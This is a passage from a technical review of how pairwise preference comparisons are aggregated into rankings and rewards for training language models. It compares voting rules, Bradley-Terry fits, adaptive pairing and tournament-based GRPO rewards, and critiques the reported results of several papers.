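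More generally, the chance that someone picks a given response w times out of m is a polynomial of degree m in their probability of picking it once. From the data, we can therefore learn only the population averages of the first m powers of that probability. Average utility depends on the log-odds, which no polynomial matches exactly, although a higher degree gives a better approximation.

An obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap from their own answers and average the results. But the estimate is infinite whenever someone gives the same answer every time, just as in Glickman's example. Capping the estimates introduces a bias, and overcoming it takes on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. Aiyer and Shao get down to log(1/Δ) by replacing the usual estimate, the logarithm of wins divided by losses, with

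H(wins) − H(losses), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

Three wins out of three then count as 1.83 instead of infinity, and two out of three count as 0.5. The result must still be divided by the noise constant. They also propose a randomised method that stops early for most people. In one set of simulations with five items, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person.

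The assumption that repeated answers are independent is doubtful for people, who may remember their first answer and repeat it. Developers can sample a language-model judge many times, but the randomness in its answers may not reflect how much users care.

Ge and colleagues, by contrast, need only one comparison per voter because they assume that utility is a linear function of the text's embedding (its numerical representation). They also assume that all voters have equally strong preferences overall. Answers about other pairs then help show how much people care about a particular pair.

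Their method picks a random direction in the embedding space for each voter, has the voter compare two responses that differ in that direction, and averages the directions that voters favour. The rescaled average estimates the average voter's preferences. Estimating average utility to within ε requires a number of voters proportional to the number of dimensions and to 1/ε². With 1,000 dimensions and ε at 0.1, that is on the order of 100,000 voters. The guarantee doesn't apply to a fixed list of six responses, which has only 15 pairs and therefore 15 directions.

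Ge and colleagues also show that one question per voter can reveal the whole distribution of preferences if it asks whether the voter *strongly* prefers one response to another. They prove this for almost any definition of "strongly", but give no bound on the number of voters needed.

### Choosing pairs as results come in

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several ways to choose pairs and combine the results. They simulated 100 items whose true values followed a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. Simulated annotators usually picked the item with the higher value, but could make mistakes or declare a tie. They measured the correlation between estimated and true values using between 500 and 20,000 comparisons, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

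The methods included a Bradley-Terry fit, a Borda count and Elo ratings, all with random pairs. Elo is a chess rating system that updates scores after each result. Two other methods paired items adaptively:

- A Swiss tournament pairs items with similar running scores.
- Swiss InfoGain favours pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50.

The researchers also tested a method they call Borda–Copeland, which compares every pair and counts wins. Despite the name, this is simply Borda.

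With random pairs and a budget of about 550 comparisons, Bradley-Terry beat Borda and Elo. It also beat a method that switched from random pairs to Swiss pairs halfway through. Only the two fully adaptive methods did better, so the improvement came from choosing pairs adaptively rather than from replacing the Bradley-Terry fit with a voting rule. Better score updates can't explain the Swiss tournament's lead either, because it used Elo, which did worse than Bradley-Terry on random pairs.

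Bradley-Terry probably beat Borda because each item was compared with only about 11 of the other 99. By chance, some items were compared with stronger opponents than others, and Bradley-Terry adjusts for this while Borda's count of wins doesn't. Borda did worse despite a small advantage, since its pairing scheme gave every item the same number of comparisons.

Borda–Copeland needed more than 15,000 comparisons to clearly overtake Swiss InfoGain. Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do the same, and about 20,000 to match Borda–Copeland. This last result is also mainly due to the choice of pairs, because a full Bradley-Terry fit on the same complete set of pairs would have ranked the items in the same order as Borda.

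The paper gives inconsistent comparison budgets for Swiss InfoGain. In the first experiment, every method that doesn't compare all pairs is supposed to use around 550 comparisons. In the second, with the same number of items, Swiss InfoGain needs "fewer than 2500" on average. The reported savings of 83% and 86% are calculated from 2,500 comparisons, against 15,000 and 17,500. If Swiss InfoGain also used nearly 2,500 in the first experiment, it had more than four times as many comparisons as the Bradley-Terry fit it beat. The printed pseudocode doesn't show which budget was used, because it has no step that limits the number of pairs in each round. The ordinary Swiss tournament used about 500 comparisons in both experiments, so its lead over Bradley-Terry is better evidence for adaptive pairing.

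The formula for win probabilities doesn't match the percentages in the paper either:

| Gap in value | Percentage in the paper | Formula as printed (base e) | Standard Elo formula (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 56% | 64% |
| 200 | 72% | 62% | 76% |
| 400 | around 90% | 73% | 91% |

With base e, the log-odds are 2.3 times smaller, so close comparisons need about five times as many labels for the same accuracy. The number of labels at which one method overtakes another therefore depends on which base the simulation used.

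Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also stopped the Bradley-Terry fit after 20 small steps. The scores start equal, and the first step changes each one in proportion to the item's wins minus half its comparisons, much like a Borda count. Later steps adjust for the strength of opponents. A rough calculation suggests that with 550 comparisons the scores had moved less than halfway to the full fit. Stopping early acts as regularisation, so it could have helped or hurt.

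### Why adaptive pairing matters less with six responses

One hundred items form 4,950 pairs, so 550 comparisons cover at most a ninth of them. Six responses form only 15 pairs, so developers can often label them all.

Heckel and colleagues' formulas suggest that an adaptive plan saves less on a short list when the items' true scores are evenly spaced and the aim is to find the best one. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a fixed plan needs about 38 times as many comparisons as an adaptive one for 100 items, but only about 2.4 times as many for six. Most of the saving comes from dropping items that clearly can't win, and a short list has few of those.

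If the judge never makes mistakes, an efficient sorting algorithm needs at most 10 comparisons to sort six items, instead of the 15 needed to compare every pair. For 100 items, it needs at most 534 instead of 4,950.

Adaptive pairing also makes developers wait for each round of labels before choosing the next pairs, and the unequal number of labels per pair can change the ranking from a Bradley-Terry fit or a simple count of wins. With six responses, it makes sense to label every pair equally often first and then collect more labels on the closest pairs. The extra labels make the Copeland ranking more reliable. The Borda ranking should use each response's share of wins in each pair instead of the raw totals.

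### Choosing pairs before labelling

Developers can also choose informative pairs before collecting any labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many responses to each prompt, which is cheap, and paying annotators to compare only selected pairs. The paper applies this method to direct preference optimization (DPO).

Their method represents each response by a list of features. One matrix, Σ, summarises which differences in features the chosen pairs would reveal. Another, I, measures how much errors in each direction would affect the tuned model. Han and colleagues prove that, with n labels, the loss in the training objective is roughly proportional to

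trace(I Σ⁻¹) / n,

and that no method can do much better with the same pairs. They therefore choose pairs that make the trace small. The exact matrices depend on preferences that nobody knows yet, so the method calculates them from the starting model. The proof assumes that people follow a Bradley-Terry model and that the tuned model can represent the ideal solution.

In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, this method reduced the loss by 4–44% compared with Dope, an earlier design method, and by 58–61% compared with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. In related simulations, choosing responses by their probability under the starting model worked poorly, because the most common responses were not the most informative to compare.

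Han and colleagues then tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with 175 labels. In one test, they generated eight responses to each prompt and chose one of the 28 pairs. Their method balanced positive sentiment against staying close to the starting model better than a baseline that always compared the first two responses. The result was similar when they chose 175 prompts from a pool of 1,000, with one pair for each.

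They also tuned Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. GPT-4.1 judged the tuned model's answers better than the dataset's chosen responses more often when their method selected the comparisons than when they used the first ones in the file. This experiment tested the selection of prompts, because the dataset already had one labelled pair of responses for each prompt. The baselines in both language-model experiments were also weak, since neither selected comparisons for how informative they were.

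*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to longer lists. The method uses the items' features to choose small groups for annotators to rank, and a statistical model combines the results into one ranking. The paper reports that this reduced the number of labels about tenfold on Nectar, a preference dataset.

Both methods need fewer labels because they use features to apply what they learn from one comparison to other responses. Voting rules can't do this because they don't use features. If developers label only one pair per prompt, as Han and colleagues did, every voting rule picks the winner of that pair, so voting adds no information beyond the label.

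## Ranking small groups of outputs during training and answer selection

Voting rules have more comparisons to combine when a training algorithm generates a group of outputs for each prompt and a language-model judge compares them. Several research groups have recently trained models on such comparisons and reported large improvements.

These results can support two claims. The first is that a judge gives a better training signal when it compares outputs than when it scores each one separately. The second is that a voting rule ranks outputs better than a Bradley-Terry model fit to the same comparisons. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because a Bradley-Terry fit also uses comparisons. Most of the recent training studies bear only on the first claim.

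### How GRPO turns scores into a training signal

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The further the advantage is above or below zero, the more training raises or lowers the output's probability. GRPO also limits how far probabilities can move in one step. Older algorithms such as PPO train a second network to predict a typical score for the prompt, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean.

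After the subtraction and division, only the relative spacing of the scores matters. Scores of 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84 and scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 both give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A ranking is therefore enough to train on. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the top output a reward of 1, the last output 0, and the others evenly spaced rewards in between. With eight outputs, the advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22.

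A ranking leaves out how much better one output is than another. If four outputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the best one has an advantage of 1.69 when GRPO uses the scores, but 1.34 when it uses the ranks. Ranks also produce as strong a training signal when the outputs are equally good and the judge is guessing as when the outputs really differ.

Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring outputs separately has a similar weakness. As a model improves, the judge scores nearly all of the model's outputs between 0.8 and 0.9. Rescoring an output changes its score by about as much as scores differ between outputs. Dividing by the small standard deviation then turns random errors into large advantages. Converting the scores to ranks wouldn't solve this, because noisy scores produce a noisy ranking. Comparing two outputs side by side helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes that way.

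### A full round-robin is a Borda count

In a round-robin, the judge compares every output with every other. Each output's reward is its win rate, which is its number of wins (the Borda count) divided by N − 1, where N is the size of the group. The division makes no difference to GRPO because GRPO rescales the rewards.

In the example with five annotators, the win rates are 70% for R, 60% for B and 20% for G, which give advantages of +0.93, +0.46 and −1.39. The Bradley-Terry scores give almost the same advantages: +0.92, +0.47 and −1.39. The Copeland ranking gives +1.22 for B, 0 for R and −1.22 for G. Replacing the win rates with a Bradley-Terry fit would therefore hardly affect training here, while switching to Copeland would give B the largest advantage instead of R.

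A single judge usually gives one verdict per pair. Borda, Copeland and a Bradley-Terry fit with a small penalty then all give the same order, as explained earlier, as long as each counts a tie as half a win. A full round-robin with one verdict per pair therefore can't show whether Borda or Copeland is better than a Bradley-Terry fit. (Near-duplicate outputs, which are common when one model writes the whole group, distort these win rates as they distort any Borda count.)

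### Cheaper tournaments

A round-robin takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for eight outputs and 120 for sixteen. Zhang and colleagues tested it against four cheaper formats:

- In anchor-based ranking, the model writes one output by always choosing the most probable next word. The judge compares every other output with this anchor, and the scores it gives determine the ranking.
- A Swiss tournament repeatedly pairs outputs that have the same number of wins and losses.
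- Double elimination starts from a random bracket and removes an output after its second loss.
- Seeded single elimination first ranks the outputs against an anchor, then uses that ranking to keep strong outputs apart in the early rounds of a knockout.

They used each format to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, to plan trips with tools such as map and train searches. They gave the judge, a larger Qwen model, each output's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final plan. The judge evaluated every pair in both orders, so each comparison took two calls.

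| Format | Comparisons for eight outputs | Win rate of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | about 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9% |

To measure the win rate, two judges compared the model's plans with reference plans from stronger models on 250 test prompts. The win rate was 16.4% before reinforcement learning.

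Seeding probably helps because a random bracket can eliminate good outputs early. In a random knockout with eight outputs, the second-best has a 3 in 7 chance of being in the same half as the best. If it is, and the judge is accurate, it will lose to the best before the final.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded single elimination estimates advantages almost as accurately as the round-robin, since the two trained models performed about equally well. This evidence is indirect, because training on somewhat different rankings could produce equally good models. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is also well within the sampling error of roughly 3 points for 250 prompts.

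If the judge is consistent and one output beats all the others, both formats rank it first, but they can rank the rest differently. Half of the outputs leave the knockout after one match, and the judge's average scores then decide their order.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a knockout several times, drawing a new random bracket each time instead of seeding it. An output earns one point for each win, and its reward depends on its total over all the knockouts. Every output meets a random opponent in the first round, so over many repeats its average first-round points approach its Borda win rate. Later rounds add points for beating outputs that have already won, so wins over strong opponents count more.

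The format also changes the size of the training signal. One knockout among eight outputs gives 3 points to the winner, 2 to the runner-up, 1 to each losing semi-finalist and none to the other four. The winner's advantage is 2.02, compared with 1.53 for first place in an evenly spaced ranking.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports using web search, with the 72-billion-parameter version as the judge. They tested the trained models on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks.

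| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Score after 600 steps | Score after 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five methods with separate scores | 8 or more | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Round-robin win rate | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

More knockouts did not consistently help. Three knockouts gave the best result of the five knockout settings after 600 steps and the worst after 1,100. Each setting had only one training run, so much of this variation may be chance.

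Yang and colleagues also tested five settings in which the judge picks two winners from each group of four. Averaged over all ten tournament settings, the score was 47.1 after 600 steps and 51.8 after 1,100, about one point above the round-robin each time. Comparing only the best of the ten settings with the round-robin probably overstates the tournament's lead.

The reduction in computation is clearer, since three knockouts took 21 judge calls per prompt instead of the 28 in a round-robin, and cut training time from 88.6 to 67.8 hours. As in the travel-planning study, the evidence for the knockout format comes from the trained models' performance, not from a direct comparison of its rankings with a round-robin's.

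### Selected opponents and a Bradley-Terry fit

Comparisons can also help on tasks where a program checks the answers. If all eight attempts at a mathematics problem are right, or all are wrong, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a judge compare the reasoning in such groups, but they use the program's rewards as usual in groups with both right and wrong answers. They trained Ministral 3 8B, an open model from Mistral, with an algorithm that calculates advantages the same way as GRPO. The judge handled a little under half of the groups.

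One version of the method compares every pair of attempts and ranks them by win rate. Another version needs fewer comparisons because it compares each attempt, as soon as it is finished, only with the best, the worst and the median of the earlier ones. The second attempt is compared with one earlier attempt, the third with two, and each of the remaining five with at most three, so a group of eight needs at most 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 comparisons.

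The version that uses less compute compares different attempts against different opponents, so Zhou and colleagues replace raw win rates with a Bradley-Terry fit and add a penalty to keep the scores finite.

| Reward | Groups the judge handled | Judge calls per judged group | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | None | 0 | 46.3 |
| Separate scores | All | 8 | 47.3 |
| Round-robin win rate | All | 28 | 51.6 |
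| Separate scores | Only those with identical rewards | 8 | 51.3 |
| Round-robin win rate | Only those with identical rewards | 28 | 53.5 |
| Selected opponents and Bradley-Terry | Only those with identical rewards | up to 18 | 53.9 |

The average covers six tests of mathematics, science and programming. The methods that used the judge only where needed also wasted fewer attempts. Training with the program alone discards groups with identical rewards and generates replacements, which took 908 attempts per training step, compared with 455 for the version with selected opponents.

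The last two rows differ by 0.4 points, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of the Bradley-Terry fit, because the opponents changed as well. The round-robin did about 3 points better on two of the six tests. Both were 30-question contests, so 3 points is about one question.

Isolating the effect of the Bradley-Terry fit would require scoring the same selected comparisons twice, once with raw win rates and once with Bradley-Terry scores. Zhou and colleagues don't report this test. Fitting the model to the full round-robin would be less informative, because it would rank the attempts in the same order as raw win rates. The case for the fit therefore rests on the argument about unequal opponents, which is sound, but the experiment doesn't show how much the adjustment matters in a group of eight.

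### Comparisons against separate scores

All three training studies test whether comparing outputs works better than scoring them separately. Zhou and colleagues' results are among the easiest to interpret. When the judge handled only the groups with identical rewards, using round-robin win rates gave a result of 53.5, compared with 51.3 for separate scores. When it handled every group, the results were 51.6 and 47.3, respectively.

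Two other differences may have contributed. When scoring attempts separately, the judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, so many attempts in a group probably tied. It also made 28 calls per group for the round-robin but 8 for the separate scores. A finer scale, or an average of several scores for each attempt, might have narrowed the gap.

Yang and colleagues used the same judge, criteria and training data for every method. After 600 steps, the round-robin scored 46.3, while the five methods with separate scores ranged from 36.0 to 42.8. Extra judge calls probably don't explain this lead, because three of the five methods scored each criterion in its own call, using 40 to 56 calls per prompt.

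The lead didn't last. After 1,100 steps, the round-robin had 50.6 points and GDPO, the best method with separate scores, had 50.7. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that standardises the parts of a reward separately. The best tournament led the round-robin by 4.52 points, which the paper presents as its headline gain over the strongest baseline, and led GDPO by 4.38.

A model might learn only to score well with the judge that trained it, so Yang and colleagues had a different judge score the models from step 600. The methods with separate scores got between 24.2 and 33.5, the round-robin got 35.5, and one to four knockouts got between 38.6 and 43.1. The gaps were much smaller on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, where separate scores reached at most 50.6, the round-robin got 51.7, and the knockouts ranged from 51.1 to 52.5.

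Zhang and colleagues report the largest differences, in experiments that used seeded single elimination with groups of sixteen for trip planning and writing and groups of eight for research.

| Task | GRPO with separate scores | Seeded single elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning (win rate) | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Research reports (win rate) | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Writing (average score) | 73.6 | 80.3 |

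In the tournament, the judge saw the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, but when it scored each response separately, it saw only the final answer. The extra information could matter a lot for a model that has to learn to use tools well. The tournament's lead was smaller on the writing tasks, which required no tools.

The result for research reports is also hard to interpret because the model trained on separate scores finished only 17 of the 100 test tasks, so its win rate of 25.2% is based on 17 reports. The tournament-trained model finished 99. That is a real improvement, but it may come more from learning to finish within the length limit than from telling good reports from better ones.

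Based on the better-controlled results, comparisons probably improve the training signal, but by a few points rather than the large margins in the table above. These results are not evidence that voting rules work better than Bradley-Terry, because a Bradley-Terry fit could also have turned the same comparisons into rewards.

### Three ranking methods on the same judgments

In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) compared ranking methods on the same judgments, although they were choosing among finished answers, not training a model. They collected solutions to four mathematics contests of 30 problems each. Between 15 and 58 language models had attempted each contest, and each model had produced four solutions per problem.

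For each problem, the researchers sampled from the solutions and kept the four most common final answers. A judge model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, compared pairs of solutions in both orders and estimated the probability that one was better. The researchers then ranked the answers with Copeland, Elo and a Bradley-Terry fit, and checked whether the top answer was correct.

The table shows the percentage of problems each method got right, averaged over samples of 10%, 20% and 50% of the solutions. The last two rows are simpler methods that use no comparisons.

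| Method | AIME | BRUMO | HMMT February | HMMT November | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.9 | 93.2 | 84.9 | 76.7 | 86.2 |
| Copeland | 89.5 | 93.4 | 79.7 | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| Elo | 78.8 | 87.7 | 78.6 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Highest separate score | 88.1 | 94.4 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 88.8 |
| Most common answer | 93.9 | 98.0 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 94.8 |

Bradley-Terry beat Copeland by 1.2 points on average, almost entirely because of HMMT February, where it led by 5.2 points (between one and two problems out of 30). On the other three contests, the two methods were within a point of each other, and Copeland was ahead on two of them.

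Bradley-Terry also had more information because it used the judge's probabilities, whereas Copeland and Elo counted only which answer the judge favoured. Copeland therefore treated a 51% preference the same as a 99% preference. Ignoring the size of a majority is part of the Copeland rule, so the comparison is fair, but the result might differ with a judge whose probabilities are less reliable.

Elo did poorly partly because of how the researchers set it up. A single comparison could change a rating by up to 400 points, while chess federations typically set that limit between 10 and 40. The final ratings therefore depended heavily on which comparisons came last.

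Yao and colleagues also ran a version of Borda that sums the judge's probabilities. Without separate scores, it averaged 86.17%, the same as Bradley-Terry to two decimal places, as expected with balanced comparisons.

All the ranking methods did worse than picking the most common answer, which requires no judge. They also got worse when they had more solutions to choose from. On HMMT November, the Bradley-Terry fit fell from 83.7% with a tenth of the solutions to 68.0% with half of them. A tenth of that pool is six solutions, which often agree. A larger sample is more likely to include several wrong answers, and the judge may prefer one of them.

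The results were different when Yao and colleagues repeated the test on AIME with solutions from only the 3, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 weakest models. Averaged over these six settings, Bradley-Terry was right 55.2% of the time, Copeland 54.0% and Elo 41.4%. The most common answer was right only 50.3% of the time, probably because weak models often make the same mistakes. Bradley-Terry beat Copeland in the settings with 15 or fewer models, but Copeland did better with 20 and 30.

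This study also gives mixed evidence on whether comparisons work better than separate scores. Picking the solution with the highest separate score beat Bradley-Terry 88.8% to 86.2% in the main test, but lost 52.1% to 55.2% with the weak models.

Yao and colleagues propose a method that combines separate scores with comparisons. It adds up the separate scores of all the solutions that reach an answer, which favors common answers, and then adds a term based on comparisons. In the main test, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 84.7% without the separate scores and 96.5% without the comparisons. The choice of information therefore mattered much more than the choice between Bradley-Terry and Copeland.

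### Tuning directly on rankings

Developers can also train on a ranking without reinforcement learning. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, extend direct preference optimization (DPO) from pairs to longer lists. They generated several responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. In the main tests with rankings, each list had five responses, and the training data recorded the best two in order.

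The rankings came from one reward model's scores, so there were no conflicting preferences to combine, and every voting rule would have returned the same order. The experiments therefore test how to train on an existing ranking and do not test either of the two claims.

Tang and Feng used two models of how a ranking arises. One, the multinomial logit model, extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. The probability of choosing a response with score s is e^s divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the responses on the list. To get the probability of a particular first and second choice, one removes the first choice, applies the formula to the remaining responses, and multiplies the two probabilities.

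The other model, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the responses. The probability of choosing a response is multiplied by a constant φ, which is less than 1, for every better response on the list. With two responses, the better one wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), no matter how much better it is. The Kemeny rule gives the best estimate when the error rate is constant in this way. For pairs, the training loss is a smoothed count of the comparisons the model contradicts, with more weight on prompts where preferences seem more consistent.

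The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are sets of test prompts on which a judge compares the tuned model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4.

| Training method | Data from each prompt | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
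| Multinomial logit | Top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ | One pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The second and third rows use the same rankings, and both methods make Bradley-Terry assumptions. The large gap between their results suggests that treating a ranking as a whole works better than splitting it into pairs. Ranking the top two of five responses implies seven pairs, which DPO treats as independent evidence. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted for a similar reason.

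The two rows with one pair per prompt are the closest comparison here between the Bradley-Terry loss and a Kemeny-like one. Mallows-RMJ scored 8.5 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, but 1.9 points lower after the adjustment for length. Much of its advantage may therefore come from longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. The two losses also differ in the extra weight given to some prompts.

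Recording more of the ranking did not clearly help. With five responses, Mallows-RMJ scored 53.0% on AlpacaEval when the data included the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the top four. On Arena-Hard the figures were 37.2%, 37.7% and 37.4%. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places add more noise because they are harder to rank reliably.

The gains also varied between base models. With Mistral 7B, Mallows-RMJ with the top two had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 29.6%, compared with 23.3% for DPO. It scored lower than DPO with Gemma 2 9B, at 55.6% to 58.0%.

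## Transparency and the scoring of new responses

Anyone who has the comparison matrix can check a voting rule's result, but the rule ranks only the responses that somebody compared. A reward model can score any response, but the score comes from a large neural network, without an explanation. Developers therefore have a reason to use a voting rule when they have to defend a ranking, and a reward model when they need scores for a constant stream of new responses.

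### Three kinds of transparency

People who ask for a transparent method may want to check the calculation, know what value judgment it involves, or know why one response ranked above another. A method can be transparent in one of these ways but not the others.

| Method | Checking the calculation | Value judgment | Reason for a response's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Add up wins | Every win counts equally | Its total wins |
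| Copeland | Count majorities | The size of a majority is irrelevant | The opponents it beat |
| Kemeny | Easy without cycles, harder with them | Every contradicted comparison counts equally | The total for the whole order |
| Bradley-Terry fit | Put the scores into the score equations | Same as Borda if comparisons are balanced | Its wins and the strength of its opponents |
| Reward model | Rerun the network | Depends on the loss, the data and the network | Only the score |

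In the example with five annotators, checking the Borda totals takes three additions. A reader can check the Kemeny order B, R, G without going through all six orders, because it agrees with the majority on every pair and no order can do better. When majorities form a cycle, every order contradicts at least one of them, so the reader has to compare different orders.

Bradley-Terry scores have to be computed by machine, but a reader can check them against the score equations with a calculator. Rerunning a reward model confirms only that the developers reported its output correctly. Someone would have to repeat the training to check that the model's weights follow from the comparisons.

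A specialist who hears "Borda" knows the value judgment behind the rule, that a minority can outweigh a majority, but other people need to be told. Developers usually present the Bradley-Terry loss as a statistical model, so they may make the same judgment without stating it.

The last column of the table shows how the comparisons led to a response's rank. It doesn't explain why the annotators made those choices, and asking them may not reveal their reasons. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from AI responses with the ratings they give. Length had the strongest association with ratings after adjusting for the prompt, the model and the response's position, although the survey had no question about length. The measured features also left most choices unexplained. When people later chose between two responses from the same model, weights estimated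 from their earlier ratings predicted the choice 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Explaining a result

Publishing all the comparisons lets people check a result, but Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025) argue in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* that this is more information than most people need and gives them little insight. They look for the smallest set of comparisons that guarantees an item a win or a tie for first place, regardless of how the other comparisons turn out.

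For the five annotators, eight of the fifteen comparisons are enough to prove that R at least tied for first under Borda. These are R's seven wins and one of G's two wins over B. B took part in ten comparisons and lost three of these eight, so it can't have more than seven wins. Adding G's other win over B proves that R won outright. Under Copeland, B's six wins are enough to prove that B won, because they give it a majority over both opponents.

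These explanations grow quickly as the number of responses increases. With six responses and five annotators, explaining a Borda winner takes between 21 and 60 of the 75 comparisons, according to Contet and colleagues' formulas. Explaining a Copeland winner takes between 5 and 10 of the 15 majority results.

Explaining a reward model's score requires experiments. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to describe why a reward model scored one response higher than another, and tested each explanation by editing the responses. If the explanation was that the higher-scoring response gave a concrete example, adding an example to the other response should raise its score, and removing the example from the first should lower it.

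Across three reward models, explanations from the best explainer for each passed both tests 48%, 41% and 45% of the time. Those from GPT-4o, without special training, passed 35% to 38% of the time. Some explanations may have failed because the edits can change more than the intended feature. Even so, a plausible explanation of a reward model's score is more likely than not to fail a direct test.

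Another approach is to build the reward model from parts people can interpret. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a model that calculates its score as a weighted sum of many features. One feature activates on text that offers guidance and support, and it raises the score. This description of the feature is approximate, because a few of the texts that activate it don't fit.

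A voting rule doesn't solve this problem if a language-model judge makes the comparisons. Suppose the judge tends to choose whichever response appears first. The Borda scores would correctly count each response's wins, and the arithmetic would be easy to check, but the published table would not reveal the bias. The judge can write a reason for each choice, though the reason may not describe what decided it. Developers can test these reasons with the same kind of edits that He and colleagues used on reward models, and they can show the judge each pair in both orders.

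### Scoring responses that nobody has compared

If a model answers the colour prompt with a fourth colour, a voting rule needs fifteen more judgments, because each of the five annotators has to compare the new answer with R, G and B. The new answer could also change the Borda order of the other three. Training constantly produces new responses. With eight responses to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts, a full round-robin would take 868,000 comparisons, while a reward model would calculate 248,000 scores.

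Dai and Fleisig point out that this changes what it means for a rule to work well. Voting theorists ask whether a rule respects the preferences of a fixed set of voters over a fixed list of candidates. Reward model developers also need the rule to respect the preferences of people who didn't take part, about responses that didn't exist when the comparisons were made.

They rewrite several voting axioms for this purpose. In their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population values response a more than response b by at least some margin, the reward for a must exceed the reward for b by that margin, whether or not anyone compared the two. They drop other axioms, such as the requirement that a majority's first choice should win, because choosing a single winner is no longer the main goal.

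The paper's rewritten version of Condorcet consistency requires a higher reward for the response with the higher average utility, which the paper describes as capturing majority preference. But when a minority loses much more than the majority gains, this axiom requires a higher reward for the response that the majority likes less.

### Linear social choice

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* introduces linear social choice, a simple theory of voting with a reward model. Each response has a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features, using their own weights. The task is to combine the annotators' rankings into one set of weights, which can then score any new response.

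The main difference is that an ordinary voting rule may choose an order that no set of feature weights can produce. For example, if length is the only feature, the reward must either rise or fall with length, so a medium-length response can never come first.

The theory tests methods against two axioms:

- Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers a to b, a ranks above b.
- Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some possible order agrees with the majority on every pair, the method returns it.

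The paper proves that the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses violate both. The proof starts with three responses whose features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose 60% of annotators rank them in that order and 40% rank them in reverse. The best Bradley-Terry weights are about 0.27 for the first feature and zero for the second.

Each response now gets a near-copy. The copy of the third response has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Every annotator prefers this copy to the original, 60% because they care a lot about the second feature and 40% because they dislike the first. But the fitted weights barely change, because they depend mostly on the contested comparisons. The copy has less of the first feature, the only one that matters to the fit, so it ranks below the original despite the unanimous vote.

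*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the same thing can happen with a single annotator if the size of the weights is limited. The table gives a numerical version of the paper's example. The annotator's own weights are 0.5 and 1, and the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1.

| Response | Features | Value to the annotator | Fitted reward |
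|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Z | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The annotator prefers Y to Z, but the fit ranks Z above Y. Weights of 0.45 and 0.89 would reproduce the annotator's order, but they would reduce X's lead over the other two by more than half. The fit instead puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, which separates X clearly from the others, because this gives a lower loss.

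When annotators disagree, the same conflict arises even without an explicit limit. A large score gap between two responses increases the loss whenever an annotator prefers the lower-scoring one, so disagreement keeps the weights small.

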